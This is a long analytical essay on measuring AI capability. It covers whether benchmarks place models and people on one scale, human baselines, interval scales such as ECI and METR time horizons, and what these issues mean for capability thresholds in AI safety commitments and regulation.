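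This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 470 people differ from one another, while the 100 runs come from one model and differ only because it chooses its words partly at random. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times would probably produce low loadings too, because their open-mindedness would hardly change. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable. They add that earlier experiments, in which a model played different characters, also failed to find invariance.

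Personality questionnaires differ from ability tests because they ask test-takers to describe themselves. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite. Ability tests ask test-takers to perform a task, such as repairing a software bug, and a successful repair counts regardless of what happened inside the model.

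An ability score therefore shows at least what the test-taker did on those items, but people may infer too much from it. A person who passes the bar exam has probably also learned not to invent court cases. Language models have passed the exam too, but Sühr and colleagues note that a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that AI had generated. Ability tests are also more fragile than questionnaires in one respect, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability.

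Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on the same test can be informative, but they object to treating similar scores as proof of a shared trait. For ability tests, the best way to check that objection is to compare the results question by question.

### Questions that people and models find hard

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues used a physics test that had never appeared online, so the models could not have memorised it. They gave each of its 21 questions to three models 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 first-year students.

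| | Students | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 62% | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Drone crossing a river | 84% | 0% | 40% | 93% |
| Pendulum in free fall | 31% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The most extreme result came from a translation problem. GPT-5.2 got the first question wrong 97% of the time, although 87% of students got it right. The English version used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity that the original Italian wording lacks. When Tufino and colleagues changed it to "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word, so the faulty wording put only one of the three models at a disadvantage. The table uses the corrected wording.

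GPT-5.2's failure on the drone question was more persistent. The question shows a boat moving along a river while a drone flies straight across, and asks for the drone's speed relative to the boat. GPT-5.2 misread the drawing in all 30 attempts, then applied the right physics to its misreading. The main test ran with GPT-5.2's extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised the model's overall score to about 85% and its score on the pendulum question to 100%, but its score on the drone question stayed near zero.

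GPT-5.2 therefore beat the students overall but failed completely on a question that most of them found easy. This stable reversal is evidence against putting this model and these students on one scale. GPT-5.2 may still know the physics, because the question also requires reading a drawing. Gemini 3 Flash beat the students on both questions in the table, so a single scale could fit that model and the students much better.

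Tufino and colleagues also found that a model's wrong answers were usually the same option, while students' wrong answers were spread over several. Some of this difference comes from the study's design, because thirty attempts by one model should agree more than single attempts by 267 different people.

#### Easy and hard questions on large exams

If people and models share a scale, roughly the same questions should be hard for both. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for people was known from real test results. They estimated each question's difficulty for AI from the errors of 21 models, then compared the difficulty rankings for people and AI.

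| Exam | Correlation with difficulty for people | Hardest third for people: over 90% of models succeed | Easiest third for people: under half of models succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The last two columns give the share of questions in each third. Ceiling effects partly explain the low correlations, which makes them weaker evidence against a common scale. For about three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, so there is little variation in difficulty to compare.

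The last column is a better test of whether people and models share a scale. If they do, test-takers who can answer the hard questions should rarely fail the easy ones. Consistent with this, the questions that most models got wrong were almost never easy for people. These results are compatible with one scale on which most of the models rank above the students. However, the exams mainly test text, whereas GPT-5.2 failed on visual questions. Li and colleagues also removed the SAT reading and writing questions that depend on a figure.

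Weaker models sometimes resemble people more. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) compared language models with people learning a first language, a second language and mathematics, and smaller models tended to match the human pattern better than larger ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite an experiment in which the order of difficulty for GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.87 with the order for people. In their own study, Gemini 3.0 Flash tried to predict a typical pupil's answers to 15 fraction problems, and the correlation was only 0.24.

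The figure rose to at least 0.86 when Zhou and colleagues told Gemini which of five fraction skills each imaginary pupil had mastered. Gemini can evidently predict what a pupil with particular gaps would get wrong, but this doesn't mean the same problems are hard for Gemini.

Asking models to rate difficulty also doesn't settle whether they can share a scale with people. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The best models' ratings correlated moderately with the real order of difficulty, but the models underestimated how hard the questions were. These ratings show how well models predict what pupils find hard, and only a model's own errors show which questions are hard for the model itself.

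### Differential item functioning between people and chatbots

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested for DIF between people and chatbots. The human data came from 931 school students who took a 22-question chemistry test and more than 4,800 people who took the 40 mathematical questions of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

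For each question, they fitted the equation

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where R is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. R stands in for ability. If only β₂ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ does, it is non-uniform.

The method flagged ten questions on each test. On the chemistry test, four favoured chatbots and six favoured students. On the entrance exam, six favoured chatbots and four favoured people.

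Two chemistry experts then looked at the flagged questions. Chatbots did well where a firm rule gives the answer. On a question about conservation of matter, they were right 98% of the time, compared with 48% for students. They did badly on two questions with diagrams or symbols for particles in solution, scoring 48% and 67%, compared with 92% and 97% for students. The experts also saw problems with subtle wording and long calculations. They didn't examine unflagged questions, so these features may be just as common there.

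To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times on each test. The method flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any run. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged a few poor questions, including one of the original ten.

This check doesn't account for near-copies, because the random samples contained different people, while the chatbot group contained six models repeated 20 times each. A fairer check would use the answers of six people, each copied 20 times.

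Matching test-takers by the number of other questions they got right is also doubtful. If nearly half of the chemistry questions favour one side, that number is not a neutral measure of ability.

Zeinfeld and colleagues tried a second, older method that sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability. It flagged 29 of the 40 entrance questions and 17 of the 22 chemistry questions, but produced more false alarms. It flagged all 20 questions that the equation flagged, but in the opposite direction each time. The raw chemistry scores match the equation's results, so the older method's labels are probably reversed.

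The large gaps in both directions are good evidence that the two groups have different strengths and weaknesses on these tests. The number of flagged questions is much less certain. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of the DIF may come from a second ability, such as reading diagrams, and that the newest chatbots may have seen some questions in training.

### How good the human baselines are

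The educational exams come with answers from hundreds or thousands of people, but the human baselines for many AI benchmarks are based on far fewer. The Policy Lab's figure for average people on VPCT comes from three volunteers, and the one for SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from nine people. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist is one computer science doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics and scored 40%, and the domain expert is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who scored 90%. Whether a model that scores 70% is above "human level" depends on which of the two is the standard, and neither score shows how much scores vary among similar people.

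Human scores also depend on motivation. The 34.5% score for average people on MMLU comes from crowd workers, who may have had little reason to work hard on questions about law or medicine. If they hurried, the score understates what they could do. The non-experts who took GPQA were highly skilled and had incentives to do well.

The conditions also have to match. On OSWorld, which tests operating a computer, people scored 72.4%, but they didn't know the software. Regular users would probably do better, and a model may have read the manual during training. The 35% on FrontierMath comes from about 40 exceptional mathematics students and experts, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Comparing them with a model that has no search tool, or with one that can work for days, would give different answers. (Using people's working time as the unit of difficulty raises the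 same questions about who worked and under what conditions.)

The FrontierMath figure also counts every problem that at least one team solved. If ten teams each had an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, together they would solve about 65% of the problems. A fair comparison would give the model ten attempts as well, or use the score of a typical team.

Majority votes have a similar effect. If five people each answer a two-option question correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 94% of the time. The committee score on WinoGrande is also 94%, so a model that scores 90% could be below the committee but well above its individual members.

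Some human baselines are agreement rates or estimates rather than test scores. For two benchmarks of professional work in finance and law, the Policy Lab uses 79.6%, the rate at which human experts agreed with one another. The 89.8% for strong students on MMLU is an estimate from exam results at the 95th percentile, and no one person or group took the whole test.

Better baselines would help with all of this, but they wouldn't make a question work the same way for people and models. Testing a thousand well-paid volunteers would measure people's score on the drone question very precisely, but GPT-5.2 would still misread the drawing.

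### What "above human level" can mean

People and AI systems are easiest to compare on a single task. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model outscored experts answering questions in their own fields. This comparison requires a clear account of who took the test and how, but not a common scale. It doesn't show whether the model would beat the same experts at designing an experiment.

A claim about a whole axis covers more tasks, but it requires the benchmarks on that axis to work the same way for people and models. The evidence for such a claim is strongest in scientific knowledge, where models outscore people by wide margins on several tests. For agentic work, people's position on the axis differs between the lab's own runs.

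A claim that a model is better or worse than people overall is the hardest to support, because it usually depends on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose a model is 2 units above experts in science and 1 unit below them at puzzles. With equal weights, it leads by half a unit. If puzzles count for three-quarters of the total, it trails by a quarter of a unit. The scores don't determine the right weights, which depend on the purpose of the comparison.

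The weights stop affecting the ranking only if a model is ahead on every axis. In the Policy Lab's majority runs, the best models of August 2026 were probably ahead of average people on all three axes with recent data. They were not ahead of experts on every one of those axes, and in the four other runs the average person was still ahead at puzzles.

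## What a distance on the scale means

We can know that a model is ahead of people on an axis without knowing how big a two-unit lead is. To say how far one model leads another, or how fast models are improving, we need the fourth premise of the argument for one scale, that distances on the scale mean something.

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may be a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. In Lewis's view, benchmarks put models in roughly the right order, but a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. For example, a model's first few scientific breakthroughs matter far more than a later increase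 in how often it makes them.

Even on an interval scale, ratios of scores have no meaning. GPT-5's ECI of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper the same two models scored 2.65 and 1.81, a difference of 46%. Both percentages depend on the choice of zero. Ratios of gaps between scores don't, so if one lead is twice another on one of these scales, it is also twice as large on the other.

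### Why the scores can't settle the distances

Suppose models A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the usual IRT scale. The table shows two other ways to number them. The last row uses their expected scores on a reference test whose items all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Scale | A | B | C | Step from B to C, compared with A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual IRT ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | Equal |
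| e raised to the power of that ability | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 times as large |
| Expected score on the reference test | 50% | 73% | 88% | About two-thirds as large |

To use the second scale, we also raise e to the power of each item's difficulty. If all discriminations are 1, the chance of success becomes

P = ability / (ability + difficulty)

For model B on an item from the reference test, this gives 2.7/(2.7 + 1), or 73%, as before. Every other prediction also stays the same, so extra data could not favour one scale over the other. The same is true of any transformation that keeps the models in order, provided we redraw the items' curves to match.

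The equal steps in the first row therefore come from the assumption that every item has the same kind of S-shaped curve. Once researchers assume a curve, the data determine everything except the scale's zero and unit, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. But the benchmark data behind the ECI give little reason to choose this curve, since a curve with sharp corners predicted the scores just as well.

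### The Rasch reply

Followers of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch reply that some data can justify an interval scale. In a Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination, so the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty.

Suppose item x has a difficulty of 0 and item y a difficulty of 1. Model A succeeds on x half the time, and model B succeeds on y half the time, so the extra difficulty of y cancels B's advantage over A. B succeeds on x 73% of the time, and model C succeeds on y 73% of the time, so the same extra difficulty cancels C's advantage over B. The two advantages are equal in a sense that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, because we only had to check which success rates were the same.

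For this to work, the trade-offs must be consistent across all test-takers and items. For example, the items' order of difficulty must be the same for every test-taker. Another condition, double cancellation, applies to any three test-takers P, Q and R and any three items. If P does at least as well on item 1 as Q does on item 2, and Q does at least as well on item 3 as R does on item 1, then P must do at least as well on item 3 as R does on item 2. The general theory of such conditions is called additive conjoint measurement.

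AI benchmarks often fail these conditions. On Epoch's curves, a model at 140 scores lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but the order reverses for a model at 150. Moving from 140 to 150 multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML, so the same distance on the scale corresponds to a different improvement on each benchmark. Researchers could keep only the benchmarks that fit a Rasch model, but the scale would then describe a narrower set of tasks.

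Even data that fit the Rasch model perfectly don't determine which scale to use. On the table's second scale, the odds of success are ability divided by difficulty, so the extra difficulty of y cancels a ratio between the models' abilities instead of a difference. The data show that the two trade-offs are equal, but treating them as equal amounts of ability is a convention. The two amounts also needn't be equally useful or dangerous.

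### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by 8.3 points per year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year afterward, which it describes as a 90% acceleration. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Two straight lines joined at a breakpoint fitted these records better than a single line, even after a penalty for the extra flexibility. The 90% interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

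The best models in April 2024 scored about 127, so the slower rate comes from scores below that level and the faster rate from scores above it. Suppose we keep the scale unchanged up to 127 and divide distances above it by 1.85. GPT-5 then drops from 150 to about 139, and progress is steady at 8.3 points a year. If we also make every benchmark's curve 1.85 times as steep above 127, the predicted benchmark scores all stay the same.

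That change is contrived, because the only reason to put a kink at 127 is to remove the speed-up. If progress sped up gradually, a gentle bend in the scale could also remove much of the speed-up. But a gentle bend couldn't hide a sudden jump in the rate, because it would stretch progress just before and just after the jump by almost the same factor. Strong evidence of a sudden jump would therefore hardly depend on the choice of curve.

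Seventeen records are too few to provide that evidence. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and Epoch AI didn't compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth.

Some claims about progress avoid the problem because they depend only on dates and the order of scores. If the best open-weight model reaches a level that the best closed model reached eight months earlier, the lag is eight months however we stretch the scale, although a lag measured in points can change.

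A second measure, METR's time horizon, uses different tasks and a different unit. Epoch AI found that progress on this measure also sped up, by 40%, starting in October 2024. How far this supports the ECI result depends on how METR's measure works.

### Human time as a unit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do, defined as the time people need to do them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Each model tries every task six times.

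Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 of these tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no usable measured times and relied on an expert's value. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c − k × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and c and k are two numbers estimated for that model. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which p is one half, which is 2 to the power c/k. Suppose c is 4.2, k is 0.6 and t is in minutes. Then c/k is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. The model has a 65% chance on a 64-minute task and a 35% chance on a 256-minute task, and its 80% horizon is only 26 minutes.

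The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

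#### The latest results and the ceiling

By early 2026, the best models were solving most of METR's tasks, so their horizons became hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

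Long tasks are expensive to add. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful,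 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

#### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's chart plots the time tasks take humans on a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether equal distances on this axis match equal increases in difficulty for AI, estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

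The flat stretch is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of curve. If models succeed equally often on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, those tasks are equally hard for them under any transformation of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for the flat stretch, also predicted held-out results better than straight lines did on all 12 of their measures.

METR's own fit is a straight line through the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian put a set of Rasch abilities from the same data on the same axis as METR's published horizons, the two matched almost exactly. The chart may therefore show ability on a Rasch scale better than it shows human time.

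That makes METR's measure a less independent check on the ECI, because an S-shaped curve affects the distances on both. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon is also a choice. In hours, even steady doubling is an acceleration, since going from 1 to 2 to 4 hours adds one hour and then two. Epoch AI took logarithms because this makes the trend roughly straight, so its 40% speed-up means the horizon began doubling faster.

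*METR Time Horizons* treats the ECI's speed-up as a check on METR's, while Lewis thinks both may be artefacts of how the scales work. The agreement between different sets of tasks is decent evidence that progress in programming and mathematics really did speed up, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain. *METR Time Horizons* uses METR's newer task set and puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, that is slightly more than twice as fast, rather than 40% faster.

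The same uncertainty affects newer claims. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for doubled progress, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains.

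#### What the horizon depends on

Measuring capability in human time avoids one weakness of the ECI. METR fits each model's curve separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones. The horizons depend instead on the people METR timed and the tasks it chose.

METR's professionals were new to the projects they worked on, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the code would usually finish sooner, so using their times would shorten every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because doubling all the human times also doubles all the horizons and leaves the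 trend unchanged. The trend could change if METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Horizons can also be far shorter for other kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from ECI scores with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

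A model's time horizon also depends on the conditions it works under. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and GPT-5.5's horizon was only about three minutes.

How long a task takes people may have little to do with how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study of video understanding, where human time was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. On such tasks, a horizon in minutes would be easy to understand but would give little idea of which ones a model can do.

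### Rating what tasks demand

The ADeLe Team use ratings of what each task requires instead of the time humans take. Their 18 scales include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences. Each scale has a rubric, developed with several experts, for giving every task a level based on how much of that ability it requires. A question about a drug dose, for example, might need a lot of medical knowledge, some arithmetic and almost no understanding of other people.

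The team then plot each model's success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time. Each curve shows the level at which the model succeeds about half the time. These levels on all 18 scales form the model's ability profile.

The method predicts whether a model will solve a new item by comparing the item's demands with the model's profile. The team tested this on 15 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. On new items from tasks used in the fitting, the AUC averaged 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tasks left out of the fitting, it averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.73 for a small Llama model to 0.85 for GPT-4o.

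The small drop is good evidence that the ratings carry over to new tasks. The ECI can't provide such evidence, because Epoch needs scores from several models before it can estimate a benchmark's difficulty. But the 15 models are far behind today's systems, and they weren't tested as agents on long tasks. An AUC of 0.80 also means that, given one item the model solves and one it fails, the method ranks the pair wrongly about a fifth of the time.

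The team criticise the ECI because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. A rubric avoids this because an item's demands stay the same no matter who takes the test. But the results depend instead on the team's theory of which abilities exist and what counts as a higher level of each.

They checked 14 benchmarks by comparing the abilities each is supposed to measure with the abilities its items demand according to the rubrics. The highest validity score was 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including sets of questions from the SAT and the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The benchmarks may be badly designed, or the rubrics may divide up abilities differently than the test makers do.

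The team reply that the initial choice of scales isn't very important, provided researchers test how well the scales predict results and keep the useful ones. Good predictions are a fair reason to use the ratings, but they don't make the levels equally spaced. If someone renumbered a rubric's levels from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 4 and 8, a method that allowed for any rising or falling pattern would predict results equally well. Whether a model improves as much from the second level to the third as from the third to the fourth depends on how the experts defined those levels.

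## What follows for safety commitments tied to a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires some action, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to training. When these decisions depend on a score, an error of a few points can let a dangerous model through or hold back a harmless one. How accurate the scale must be depends on the comparison the commitment requires.

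### The commitments and proposals

Company safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

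Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for doubled progress, and the company tracks the pace of progress with its own index. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the index as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A rule that sets a limit of 150 would therefore have to specify which index it uses.

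Other proposals aim to slow the whole field. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they met a concrete milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

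Kaplan welcomed the idea in December but wanted more than one measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

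Some existing laws set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

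A draft US law would go further by limiting the speed of AI progress. Three members of Congress from both parties released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November (Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). CAISI could also limit the inputs to development. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

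### What each commitment needs from the scale

| Commitment | What it compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's trigger for its own next model | New and old models from one developer | Tests work alike within one family and training regime |
| A limit shared by rivals | Models from different developers | Equal intercepts (and loadings) across families |
| A clause about human level | Models and people | Tests work alike for models and people |
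| A limit on the speed of progress | One gain in ability and another | Equal distances on the scale mean equal gains |

If a threshold is meant to prevent a particular kind of harm, the score also has to track the ability to cause that harm.

#### A developer's own trigger

The scale has to meet the fewest requirements when a developer uses it to compare its next model with its last one, because any bias common to all its models cancels out. If every Claude model scores 3 points too high, the gap between two of them is still right.

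A change in training method doesn't cancel out. For example, a trigger based on loss would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o1. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An index would have registered that progress, though it might have overstated it.

#### A limit shared by rivals

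A shared threshold works as intended only if equally capable models from different developers get the same expected score. Zheng and Yang's results support comparisons between model families only when the gap is large. But when a model is close to a fixed threshold, a small gap determines whether it crosses.

Developers could avoid part of this problem by limiting changes instead of levels. Each company might promise not to reduce its own loss by more than 0.05 from today's level. A constant difference in loss between two companies' test texts would then not matter. But a drop of 0.05 could be harder to achieve on one text than on another, and the company already ahead would keep its lead.

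#### A clause about human level

A rule that applies to models "above human experts" requires a scale that measures both people and models, and the evidence for such a scale is poor outside a few areas such as scientific knowledge. A weapons threshold can often do without one, because evaluators can test people with and without access to the model. In a test the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, and evaluators measure how much access to a model raises their success rate.

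A threshold at overall human level could also come too late. Pachocki argues that an AI can be very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them.

#### A limit on speed

The highest ECI score has recently risen by 15.5 points a year. If a regulator limited growth to 10 points a year, progress at the recent rate would break the rule. But if the regulator used the rescaled version of the ECI, in which distances above 127 are divided by 1.85, the same progress would be 8.4 points a year and would comply. Both versions predict exactly the same benchmark scores, so the regulator can't use test results to choose between them.

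Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress has the same weakness. The statistical uncertainty in METR's estimate of the company's recent speed-up is also so large that the true figure could be well short of a doubling or far past it.

A regulator could instead limit inputs such as computing power, as the draft SAFE AI Act would allow. Doubling computing power means the same thing in any unit, although it may not double ability. The regulator could also define a series of levels by results on named tests and set a minimum time between one level and the next. This requires knowing only the order of the levels. The regulator would still have to decide how far apart to put them, but could base this on how much more dangerous each level is than the one below.

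### A shared limit of 150

Suppose rival developers agree to stop at an ECI of 150 until their monitoring improves. (Leading models passed that level in 2025, but the arithmetic is the same at any level.) Model A's score is right on average, but Model B's is 3 points too low because the index contains few tasks of the kind Model B's developer trains for.

Each score has a 90% interval 7 points wide, about as wide as the one Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives for Gemini 3 Pro. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 2.1 points. The table gives each model's chance of scoring 150 or more.

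| Real ability of both models | Is it past the limit? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 150 | Exactly at it | 50% | 8% |
| 152 | Yes | 83% | 32% |
| 154 | Yes | 97% | 68% |

At 152, both models should be stopped, but B has a 68% chance of being missed, compared with 17% for A. At 148, neither should be stopped, but A has a 17% chance of triggering a false alarm and B has almost none. A's developer therefore gets most of the false alarms, and B's developer gets most of the missed detections.

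More testing with benchmarks that share the same bias would make missed detections more common. If the extra benchmarks narrowed the interval from 7 points to 2, B's chance of triggering the limit would fall from 32% to 5%, because its scores would cluster more tightly around 149. A model like A, at 152, would almost always trigger the limit.

A safety margin can fix the missed detections. Suppose the developers want a 95% chance of catching any model with a real ability of 150, even if its scores are 3 points too low on average. Such a model averages 147, and 95% of its scores are above 143.5, so they have to set the trigger at 143.5. This margin is 6.5 points, 3.5 for the interval and 3 for the possible bias.

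The drawback of this margin is that model A would trigger the rule half the time at a real ability of 143.5, and 95% of the time at 147. At the recent rate of progress, models take about five months to gain 6.5 points, the full margin. The rule is also still unfair, because wherever the trigger is set, B's developer can build a model 3 points more capable than A's before reaching it, a lead of about ten weeks.

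If everyone knew about B's bias, they could add 3 points to its score. But no one can tell from the scores alone whether B's score understates its ability or B is less able, so a cautious rule has to apply the margin to every developer.

### From a general score to a particular danger

Even a perfect measure of general ability would indicate danger only indirectly. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict AI agents' scores on specific benchmarks. Some of their methods first predicted a general measure, such as the first principal component of benchmark scores or a rating from head-to-head contests, and then used it to predict the specific score.

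One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, gives a lower Cybench forecast for ordinary agents and a higher one for agents with better scaffolding, tools and prompts. A general rating can't distinguish these two cases, so whoever sets a limit on the rating has to assume how much effort an attacker would put into the set-up.

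Suppose general ability explains 75% of the variation in hacking skill among models, and a regulator sets a limit on general ability at the level where a typical model's hacking skill becomes dangerous. If the rest of the variation is normally distributed, a model whose general ability is half a standard deviation below the limit has about a one-in-five chance of already being dangerous. At a full standard deviation below, the chance is about one in 24. Such a limit may be good enough for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

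These odds assume that nobody is trying to build a hacking model. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 40 benchmarks, and only two of them test hacking. A developer takes a model that scores 145 and raises only its hacking skill, by 30 points. Its general score rises 1.5 points to 146.5, still below a limit of 150. But the model now hacks as well as one would expect from a general score of 175, above the ECI record of 174.

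Developers can specialise models in this way to some extent. Pachocki writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but has chosen other priorities. A general limit could also stop a model that poses little hacking risk, such as one that improved mainly at law and translation. Lowering the limit would catch more of the models specialised for hacking, but it would also stop more of the harmless ones.

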